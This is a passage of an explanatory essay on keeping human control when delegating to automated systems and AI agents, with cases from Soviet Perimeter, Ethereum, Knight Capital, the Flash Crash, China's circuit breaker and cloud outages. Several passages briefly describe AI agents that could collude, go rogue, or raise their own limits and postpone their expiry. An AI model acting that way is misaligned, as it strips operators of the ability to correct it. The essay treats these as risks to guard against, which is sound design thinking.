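Assured retaliation would reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because a leader who knows that the missiles will launch even if everyone in Moscow is dead can wait to see whether the warning is false. It would also weaken the case for striking first. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union's basic posture was pre-emption because well-informed leaders didn't trust their forces to survive an attack and respond. Other former officials disputed that this was ever doctrine. If Surikov was right, though, leaders who gave up control over retaliation could have gained more control over their decisions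 before an attack.

For a retaliation system to deter an enemy, the enemy also has to know about it. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on a blog about Russian nuclear forces, reproduces a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official, complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had received too little attention. Belyakov wanted the system built "with a notification to the adversary". The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, so it could reassure their own leaders but had little chance of deterring an enemy.

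### The people left in Perimeter

Former Soviet officials have given incompatible accounts of how much human judgement remained in the Soviet launch system. Korobushin told interviewers that an automatic system existed and that no one would need to push a button, because light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the launch. Surikov said that his own team had designed such a trigger, but that it was never built because Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the automatic trigger was in place, but for use only in a crisis (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

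In Blair's version, a small team carries out certain mechanical procedures and everything else is automated. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the period, puts more emphasis on the people. In an interview carried by Daily Kos (2009), he describes three or four duty officers who sit in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist. They may launch if someone has switched the system on, they have lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and there is seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page about Hoffman's book, describes this as a semi-automatic system that the Soviets built after having second thoughts about the fully automatic one.

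Hoffman's version seems the most likely. Belyakov wrote his complaint at the time, whereas the interviews rest on memory. He would hardly have complained about the neglect of a system that was already running. Surikov had good reason to boast about his invention but said it came to nothing. This evidence doesn't rule out a later change, and nobody outside Russia can check how the system is set up today.

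Even on this reading, the officers had less to decide than the description suggests, because they would have seen much the same evidence as the sensors and had no one left to ask. They could still refuse, however. The other safeguard was the switch. When Korobushin was asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, he answered that it was not on and that someone would activate it only during a crisis. Keeping it off removes the risk on an ordinary day but not in a crisis, when commanders are frightened and false signals are most dangerous. RAND lists a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

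The United States solved the same problem by delegating to people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The president gave up the decision just as completely, but to officers who could consider factors that no designer had listed in advance.

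Several nuclear powers have since promised to keep humans in control of this decision. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States committed to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. Both are political promises without inspections, and neither defines human control precisely enough to make clear whether three officers with a checklist would count. The 2022 wording is more useful because it also covers the information that reaches the decision-maker, and a president who has six minutes and one computer-generated assessment may have only nominal control.

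### Two failures on Ethereum

Ordinary people with money at stake can use software to make a commitment as firm as Perimeter's. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers keep synchronized, and its users can publish programs on it called smart contracts. Once someone has published a contract, nobody can alter it unless its code allows changes. Many users want contracts that nobody can alter, because then no company or official can change the rules after they have paid in.

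The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a smart contract. By the spring of 2016 it held about 14% of all ether, Ethereum's currency. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in the contract, which paid out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. This let the attacker withdraw the same balance repeatedly and take about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million. But under the fund's rules, the money had to stay in a separate account for about four weeks before anyone could spend it.

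Ethereum's users spent those weeks arguing over whether to rescue the investors. Opponents said that the code was the agreement, and that if the network rewrote its records for one fund, it could do the same to anyone. The developers first planned to freeze the money, but abandoned that plan when researchers found that it would open the whole network to attack. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. A minority kept running the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

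The second failure locked people out of their money without any theft. Parity, a software company, offered wallets that needed several people's approval before money could leave. To save on fees, each wallet relied on one shared contract, called a library, for most of its code. Parity had published a new version of the library in July 2017, after thieves exploited the old one, but had never registered an owner for it. On 6 November a user called the library's set-up function, became its owner, and then used a function that let an owner destroy the contract. The 587 wallets that depended on it held about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million, which their owners could still see but could not move.

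The function that destroyed the library was a kind of stop mechanism, meant for retiring a single wallet. It remained in the code when hundreds of wallets came to depend on one copy of the library. That copy had no owner, so anyone could use the function.

No wallet owner could recover the money alone, but Ethereum's users could have done so by collectively changing the software, as they had the year before. In 2018 a developer proposed restoring the library's code. The repair was technically simple, but about 55% of the vote, weighted by ether holdings, went against it, and the coins stayed frozen.

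Several differences help to explain the two results. The DAO held a far larger share of all ether than the frozen wallets did (about 0.5%), so more voters had their own money at risk. There was also a thief to stop before a deadline. Ethereum was younger at the time of the DAO rescue, and that rescue had already split it by the time the wallets were frozen. The split may matter most to anyone counting on a collective rescue, because each rescue makes people less willing to attempt another. Thousands of strangers can agree to reverse a loss, but their agreement is too uncertain to plan on.

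### When binding oneself makes sense

A good argument for commitments like these is that other people behave better when the operator can't give way. If a shop fits its safe with a time lock so that the manager can't open it at night, a robber who knows this gains nothing by threatening the manager. An override would give the robber a reason to make the threat. Similarly, a power to return stolen ether could also be used to take ether from its rightful owner, so whoever holds it becomes worth bribing or hacking.

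The argument for strategic commitment depends on another person changing their behavior in response. An operator that dismisses the crew who could run its plant by hand has made an equally firm commitment, but it deters no one. The operator has given up an option and saved only the crew's wages. Most of the delegation that operators drift into is like this, so comparing it to strategic commitment is misleading.

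Sometimes a supplier does offer something in return, such as a lower price for a long contract with no way out. In the earlier example, giving up the fallback cuts the operator's expected total from 13 to 6, so a discount of less than 7 over the two years would not cover the loss.

A commitment also protects only against the situations its author foresaw. Parity's customers had guarded against a dishonest colleague, but a stranger deleted the code. Perimeter's planners had thought hard about the death of the leadership, but from inside the bunker, a broken cable and a misread tremor during a crisis would look similar to it. Operators have less reason to bind themselves to a system they understand poorly, and they don't yet understand new AI agents well.

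Operators can often get most of the benefit of giving up control without giving it up permanently. A shop's time-locked safe still opens in the morning. Many later smart contracts let a group of key-holders replace the code, but only after a public delay during which customers can withdraw their money. Customers don't have to accept sudden changes, and the key-holders can still fix mistakes. The drawback is that customers have to trust the key-holders and watch for announcements. This compromise may not be possible for a nuclear deterrent, which allows only minutes to act. For nearly everything else an operator is likely to automate, a way to regain control after a delay is available and worth having.

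### Terms to set before delegating

An operator can write most of this into the terms on which it hands over a task. Suppose an insurer with 12 claims handlers wants an AI agent to settle household claims. It could widen the agent's scope in stages, each with its own expiry date:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who can still do the work | Permission lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft decisions for staff to check and send | All 12 handlers, full time | 3 months |
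| 2 | Pay claims of up to £500 | All 12, for half of their hours | 6 months |
| 3 | Pay claims of up to £5,000 | 5 handlers, each settling claims one day a week | 12 months |

A stage has to be long enough to reveal the faults that matter. If the agent makes a serious error in one claim out of 1,000, a trial of 100 claims has only about a 10% chance of including one. A trial of 3,000 claims has a 95% chance, but someone has to check every claim to find the error. Some faults depend on the season, so even a large number of burst-pipe claims in June won't show how the agent copes with a January storm. The insurer should also write down in advance which results would send the agent back a stage, because once managers have announced the savings, they will find reasons to treat any bad result as an exception.

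Which tasks to delegate early depends on more than the size of the payment. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework from Google DeepMind for handing tasks to AI agents. They ask delegators to consider, among other properties, how far a task's effects can be undone. Sending an email, deleting a database or executing a trade is irreversible, unlike drafting an email, so they want stricter limits on authority for those tasks. They also consider how easily someone can verify the result, and point out that monitoring critical work that is hard to check may cost so much that a human is cheaper. The insurer might therefore let the agent pay a £500 claim, which the insurer can correct next month, well before letting the agent send a letter that refuses cover to a family with no roof.

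An expiry date ends an agent's powers unless someone can justify renewing them, so the agent doesn't keep them just because nobody objected. Ordinary software contracts often do the opposite and renew automatically unless the customer remembers to cancel. When the date passes, the agent should return to the previous stage, because shutting it off altogether could leave thousands of claims unpaid and would teach managers to renew without looking. The date also has to fall while the previous stage is still possible. An expiry date on stage 3 is useless if the five remaining handlers have left.

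The fallback also needs a review date, since keeping it forever is rarely worth the money. The insurer can reapply the one-in-12 rule from the earlier example each year with fresh numbers. After three quiet years it might reasonably let the handlers go, as long as it does so deliberately and records what it would take to rehire them.

An exit plan should name the people who would take over, how many claims a day they could settle, where they would find the records, and how long the switch would take. It should also specify who pays, because a department that has already spent its savings will resist. The insurer can test the plan before stage 2 begins by settling one region's claims for a week without the agent. This early test costs little and measures half of k, the chance that the fallback works. If the handlers clear only 60% of the claims, the insurer learns this while all 12 are still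 on the payroll. It may also find that the supplier holds the case histories in a format nobody else can read, which is easier to fix before signing.

The terms should cover any other agents the agent brings in. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to pass parts of a task to other agents, and warn that each one may carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding spreads down the whole chain. An insurer that withdraws its agent's permission may find that a subcontracted agent still has access to the bank account. The insurer can forbid its agent to delegate, or require that every permission the agent grants ends when its own does.

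Some tasks should never be delegated. These include tasks where the first serious error would be irreparable, because a trial would reveal the problem too late. They also include any power over the terms of the delegation itself. An agent that can raise its own payment limit, postpone its expiry date or recommend which handlers to dismiss can remove people's ability to take back control through a series of sensible-looking steps, even if it doesn't aim to. The list of excluded tasks works best if it is short and specific. People will always argue about what counts as an "important decision", but everyone at the insurer can tell whether a person or the agent signed the letter refusing a claim.

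## Comparing the speed of harm with the speed of intervention

The terms an operator sets before delegating help only if someone can use them before the damage is done. An insurer may have the right to withdraw its automated agent's permission to pay claims at any moment, but that right does little good if the agent can empty the claims account while its supervisor is at lunch. An operator can largely work out in advance whether a person could act in time by comparing how quickly the agent could cause harm with how quickly someone could intervene.

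### Working out whether anyone can act in time

Intervention time runs from the start of a fault until a human action takes effect. It has five parts:

T = detection + diagnosis + decision + action + effect.

Detection ends when someone notices something is wrong, and diagnosis ends when they know enough to choose a response. Decision includes any phone calls and hesitation. Action includes travelling to the switch, and effect is the delay before the system responds, such as the time a valve takes to close.

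If harm builds up at a steady rate r, the total harm by the time the intervention works is

H = r × T.

An operator that can tolerate a loss of L therefore has time L/r to act. For the pumping station, L/r was 600/10, or 60 minutes, of which the engineer used 55.

Suppose the insurer's agent can pay ten claims a minute of up to £5,000 each, and the insurer can afford to lose £100,000. At worst the money leaves at £50,000 a minute, so the staff have two minutes. They need far longer:

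| Part | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A manager checks the payments once an hour | up to 60 |
| Diagnosis | Staff work out whether the claims are genuine | 20 |
| Decision | The manager finds the head of claims | 10 |
| Action | Someone revokes the agent's access | 5 |
| Effect | Payments already in the queue go out | 5 |
| Total | | up to 100 |

In 100 minutes the agent could pay out £5 million. If the staff responded twice as fast, the agent could still pay out £2.5 million, which is 25 times what the insurer can afford.

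Slowing the agent down works much better. Over 100 minutes the insurer can afford £1,000 a minute, or 12 claims an hour at the maximum size. An agent capped at that rate could still settle 288 claims a day by working around the clock, as many as 12 handlers settling 24 each, so the cap may cost the insurer very little. The insurer could also hold each payment for 24 hours, which would make customers wait longer but give staff time to catch an error.

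The calculation depends on the rate of harm and the intervention time, and people tend to be too optimistic about both. The rate should be the fastest at which the system could do harm, not its rate on a normal day. The intervention time should likewise reflect a slow response. A team that responds in five minutes nine times out of ten, and in two hours the tenth time, averages 16.5 minutes, but a two-hour delay could ruin the firm.

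Harm can also speed up. If a fault costs £1,000 in its first minute and the cost doubles every minute after that, the total after ten minutes is about £1.02 million. About half of that is lost in the tenth minute, so stopping the fault one minute sooner would roughly halve the loss.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

When Knight Capital lost control of its order software, its staff had far less time than they needed to intervene. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares, according to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges and other venues.

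The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began copying the code to its eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

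The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some early orders caused an internal system to send emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. However, Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies.

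At the open, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in an account used for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong. It also didn't display the account's limit, so staff had to know it already.

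The technology team then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders now started it there too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in another 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

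Knight's staff had 89 minutes between the first email and the market opening to find and fix one server, before the fault cost the firm any money. Once the market opened, they would have had to act within seconds to prevent the loss.

### What the $2 million limit could have done

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop linked to the limit would have acted in about a second.

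This is an average. The true rate probably rose when the attempted repair spread the fault to more servers, so it may have been lower at the start. Even at a tenth of the average, the account would have reached its limit in about eight seconds.

The same average shows how little a quick human response could have achieved:

| Orders stop after | Unwanted positions | Loss, if proportional |
|---|---|---|
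| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The losses in the table are rough estimates. A firm can sell a small unwanted position without moving the price much, so an early stop would probably have saved more than the table shows. Still, Knight might have lost $50 million even if its team had noticed the problem, understood it and shut down the router within five minutes, which would have been a very good response by most standards.

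A firm that traded as much as Knight might have hit a $2 million limit on many ordinary mornings, and staff who face constant false stops soon find a way to switch them off. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, at a cost of perhaps $7 million.

Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it would have been better still, because it could have caught the first case of the router sending out more than a customer had ordered, whatever the size of the order. Another part of Knight's order system already had the necessary information, a record that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received it. One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

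Even without an automatic stop, the staff could have disconnected the router before they understood the fault. If there had been no fault, some customers' orders would have gone unfilled for a while. Suppose this would have cost Knight $1 million, and that one more minute of investigation would have settled whether the fault was real. If it was real, waiting that minute would have cost $10 million, so disconnecting at once was the better choice if the chance of a real fault was above one in 11. Anyone who had seen the positions pile up would have put the chance far higher. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

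Where stopping is safe, stopping before the diagnosis removes what is often the longest part of the intervention time.

### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

American share prices collapsed on 6 May 2010 without any code needing to malfunction. A trader at a fund gave an algorithm the job of selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, to protect shares the fund already held. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

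High volume usually means many people are willing to trade, but much of that afternoon's volume came from fast trading firms passing the same contracts back and forth. If such trading raises volume from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a rule to sell 9% of volume raises the algorithm's sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute, even if nobody new wants to buy. The algorithm followed its operator's instructions, which made it sell fastest when buyers were scarce.

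The selling algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in those minutes, investors looking to exit sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those looking to enter bought only about 50,000. The index fell about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. By 2:45:28, waiting E-mini buy orders had fallen below 1% of their morning level.

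At that moment an automatic mechanism at the CME futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The mechanism exists because many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. When there are few buyers, one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011) explains that during the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through.

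The pause came exactly at the day's low. Prices then steadied, and the futures began to recover, followed by a large fund that tracks the index. According to FOW, the algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

This single event is weak evidence that the pause caused the whole recovery, because a stop triggered by a steep fall will often coincide with the low point if prices recover for any reason. There is some evidence that the pause helped. The algorithm went on selling while prices rose, which suggests that the market was short of buyers more than it was oversupplied by this one seller, and a pause gives buyers time to come back. However, the pause covered only the futures. A second crisis was starting in individual shares at about 2:45, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades they judged erroneous.

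CME's pause at 2:45 was automatic and lasted five seconds, which is hardly long enough for a person to read a price chart but plenty for trading software. People had decided much earlier what would trigger a pause and how long it would last. An automatic stop in effect lets people make the decision when there is no hurry, but its designers have to guess what the emergency will look like.

According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the advisory committee that reviewed the crash thought the five-second trading pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. Traders' software can replace a missing buy order in five seconds, but people need longer to find out what a government has just announced.

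### Trading halts and the market access rule

Regulators soon added longer pauses for individual stocks. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a stock on all American exchanges for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. The rule started as a six-month pilot for the companies in the S&P 500. Five minutes gives a trader time to consider whether there is a reason for a strange price.

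Any fixed trigger will miss some cases, however. A stock that fell 9% every five minutes would lose 68% of its value in an hour without setting off such a halt. A halt based on prices might also have missed most of what Knight did, since the SEC linked Knight's orders to price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks. The clearest sign of that fault was inside Knight, in the gap between what customers had ordered and what the router was buying.

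The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, deals with faults of this kind. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges, and most of it took effect in July 2011. It requires a broker to have:

- controls that block orders which would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit;
- controls that block orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
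- a regular review of whether these controls work, and a yearly certificate from the chief executive that they comply.

These controls have to act before an order reaches the market. Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades had happened, so it couldn't have met this requirement no matter how closely people watched it.

The rule had been in force for more than a year when Knight failed, and staff had concluded that the firm complied, largely by listing its existing controls and confirming that each worked as intended. Nobody had asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC attributed the wording to a drafting error that the chief executive hadn't noticed.

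Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday. The mistake lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had already cost, so it probably added little to the incentive to prevent such faults. The detailed findings were more useful to other firms, which could check their own controls against the list of those Knight lacked.

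### China's four-day circuit breaker

The usual evidence that automatic stops can do harm comes from China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker took effect there on the first trading day of the year. It was set to halt trading in Shanghai and Shenzhen for 15 minutes if an index of large companies rose or fell by more than 5%, and for the rest of the day if the move passed 7%, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

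China's stock market circuit breaker tripped on its first day, 4 January 2016. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) records that prices had been falling since the morning, and that the 15-minute halt began at about 13:13. When trading resumed, prices plunged again and the market closed early. On 7 January, the market fell through both thresholds and shut for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

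The circuit breaker gave investors a reason to sell quickly, because once the index had fallen 5%, a further drop of only 2.1% from that level ended trading until the next day. Investors who might need cash had to sell at once or risk being unable to sell that day, and if enough of them sold, they would push the index down to the threshold. Economists call this a magnet effect, though not every analysis of the intraday prices finds one in China. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said that the triggers were too low and too close together.

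The regulator agreed that the mechanism had done more harm than good, but denied that it was the main reason for the slump. Some evidence supports the denial. Share prices in Hong Kong had fallen 7% since the start of the year, according to BOFIT, so investors had other reasons to sell. But regulators have an interest in playing down their mistakes, and four days of data can't separate the mechanism's effect from these other causes.

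The failure of China's halt is a good argument against a badly placed threshold, but it doesn't apply easily to a case like Knight's. Nobody at Knight wanted the router's trades, so stopping them would have given no one a reason to hurry. In China, the halt kept millions of people from selling when they wanted to, and they could all see it coming. The CME pause was an intermediate case. It also held up people who wanted to sell, but only for five seconds, and they could still enter and cancel orders during that time.

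An operator planning an automatic stop can therefore ask how people will behave if they know it is about to act. If a bank freezes withdrawals once a tenth of its deposits have gone, customers will rush to withdraw when they hear that 8% have gone. A factory press that shuts down when a guard opens creates no such rush, because nobody gains by acting before the press stops. The operator should also plan the restart, because the pressure that triggered the stop may still be there when the stop ends, as it was in Shanghai at half past one.

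China's regulator kept control of the circuit-breaker rule throughout. It noticed that the rule was doing harm and withdrew it within four days, which is fairly quick for a government. A separate problem is whether a stop works when the system around it fails. That depends mostly on how independent the stop is of the system.

### AI agents in trading

The systems in these cases were much simpler than today's AI agents. Knight's router followed fixed rules, and the fault the engineers were looking for was in the code. When an AI agent makes a strange series of trades, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Diagnosis could then take much longer, which strengthens the case for stopping the system before looking for the cause.

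Few financial firms yet give agents much freedom. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, published a survey in October 2026 that sorted firms' agents by how independently they act. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms responding |
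|---|---|
| To support decisions that people still control | 80% |
| To take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. The survey also counts firms rather than trades, so the 2% is not reassuring by itself. A single firm can account for a large share of trading, as Knight did when it handled a tenth of the American market.

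Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). St. Clair (2026) reported in November, in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, that traders believe agents which could replace them are a long way off, partly because an agent might go rogue. Traders are well placed to judge, but they also have jobs to protect, and forecasts of slow progress in AI have often been wrong recently.

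Small investors may be adopting AI agents faster than the big firms. By July 2026, at least ten brokers had connected AI agents to their clients' live accounts, and no regulator had written a framework for the practice, according to *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026).

Officials have become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and leave markets short of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This warning about a possible future is compatible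 with his earlier statement, which described conditions at the time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), also published that November, described how recent incidents had shown the difficulty of controlling both single agents and groups of agents.

Agents can carry out thousands of transactions in seconds, too fast for a firm's usual oversight to catch a misaligned or manipulated agent, according to a commentary on Mondaq about the FCA's look ahead. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each of 1,000 transactions would need more than eight hours. Breeden concluded that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

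That leaves limits that act automatically, many of which existing rules already require. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), gave national supervisors a briefing on algorithmic trading that covers testing and pre-trade controls, the checks an order must pass before it reaches the market. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the rules generally still apply when people intervene, because trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any one feature of the order, such as its price. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* explains that the rules don't mention AI by name, but ESMA expects firms to consider its influence in their yearly self-assessments. The briefing isn't binding, and Knight's example shows that a self-assessment is of little use if it only confirms that the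 existing controls work.

Limits on each firm may not be enough if many agents react the same way. Suppose 50 firms each have an automatic stop at $100 million, and one piece of news leads each firm's agents to sell $80 million of the same bond. None of the stops is triggered, and the market has to absorb $4 billion of sales within moments. Every agent may be doing what its owner intended, so there is no fault for any firm to detect. Business Quarter reports a similar concern at the Bank, that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond.

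Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. These could act when no single firm's limit would, but they would also bring back the problem China had. Software that has learned where the threshold lies could sell ahead of it much faster than frightened investors did, and 50 copies might start selling at once. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulated markets where AI agents trade with one another, and Breeden said that this work could explore such safeguards. A simulation can't show how real firms will behave when their own money is at stake, but finding out there that two thresholds are too close together costs much less than finding out in a live market.

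## Building a stop mechanism that works when the system fails

A stop mechanism that looks fast enough on paper can still fail, because the fault that makes it necessary may also disable it. If the pumping station's hand switch sends its signal through the controller, the switch will work only until the controller fails, which is when it is needed. A stop mechanism shouldn't depend on anything that the system it stops can break. That includes power and wiring, but an engineer may also need a login to reach the switch, a screen to see that something is wrong, and a badge to enter the building.

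### Facebook, 4 October 2021

When Facebook's network failed in October 2021, its engineers found that most of their ways of repairing it depended on the network itself. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the fibre-optic network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

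A second safeguard then made the failure worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer queries to DNS, the system that turns a name like facebook.com into the numerical address of a server. Facebook designed each site to stop advertising itself to the rest of the internet if it couldn't reach the data centres, on the assumption that the site's own connection was faulty. This works well when one site has a problem, because traffic goes to the others. But when every site lost contact, they all stopped advertising themselves, and the rest of the internet couldn't find the DNS servers even though they were still running.

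Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed their entry. The equipment was hard to modify even in person. Some employees' digital badges no longer let them into buildings, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, and security engineers couldn't get to server areas to assess the damage.

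Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports that the outage lasted from late morning until the evening on the American east coast. Fred Cohen, a security researcher quoted there, called Facebook negligent, because all tools have bugs and no single act should have such large consequences. Facebook said the security measures that slowed its engineers down were worth having, since they protect the company every day and a failure like this should be rare.

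Facebook has a point, because a door that opens easily in an emergency may also open for a burglar. That justifies strong locks, but they needn't depend on the network, since a metal key in a guarded safe would still have worked.

Restarting went better. Facebook had never practised losing its entire backbone, but it had long held drills in which it took a data centre or a whole region offline, so its engineers knew how to bring services back gradually without a dangerous surge in electricity use.

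### What a shared failure does to the odds

Suppose a system fails with probability 0.01 a year, and its stop mechanism fails 5% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the probability that both happen in a given year is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or about once in 2,000 years. Now suppose that 30% of system failures also disable the stop, perhaps because both use the same power supply. In the other 70%, the stop still fails 5% of the time. The probability becomes

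0.01 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.00335,

or about once in 300 years. The shared power supply has made an uncontrolled failure nearly seven times as likely, and most of the usual improvements hardly help:

| Change to the stop mechanism | Probability that both fail in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00335 |
| Halve the stop's own failure rate, to 2.5% | 0.00318 |
| Add a second stop on the same power supply | 0.00302 |
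| Cut the share of system failures that disable the stop to 10% | 0.00145 |
| Remove the shared weakness altogether | 0.00050 |

Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem either. An operator who tries the stop every month while the system is working normally will see it work 19 times out of 20, even though it would fail about one time in three in a real emergency.

The 30% figure is invented, and a real operator would struggle to estimate it. The operator could more easily list everything the stop needs, including people and information, and cross out whatever might disappear when the system fails. For Facebook's network, crossing out the emergency connection, the diagnostic tools and the badges would have left very little on the list.

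### Amazon, 19 October 2025

Duplicate systems can seem independent when they aren't. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, ran three copies of an important program in separate locations so that losing one would do no harm. A flaw in how the copies interacted then caused a failure that none of them could repair.

The program managed DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these records, and they change constantly as equipment is added or breaks down. A program called the Planner draws up plans for where to send traffic. The three copies of the other program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The failure took five steps:

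1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The slow Enactor reached the main record for the Northern Virginia region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
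4. The second Enactor finished its work and began a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.
5. The deletion removed every address from the record.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, all new connections to DynamoDB through its main address in that region failed because the address's record was blank. Deleting the active plan had also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan. The spare Enactors couldn't help because they all worked on the same records. Having more than one Enactor had also made the fault possible, since it occurred when two of them interfered with each other.

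Engineers therefore had to repair the record by hand. They traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15, temporary fixes had restored some internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery, and by 2:25 the engineers had restored all the DNS information. Customers could connect again by 2:40, as their computers discarded stored copies of the bad record. Diagnosis took 50 minutes, the repair took 107, and it was another 15 before the repair took full effect.

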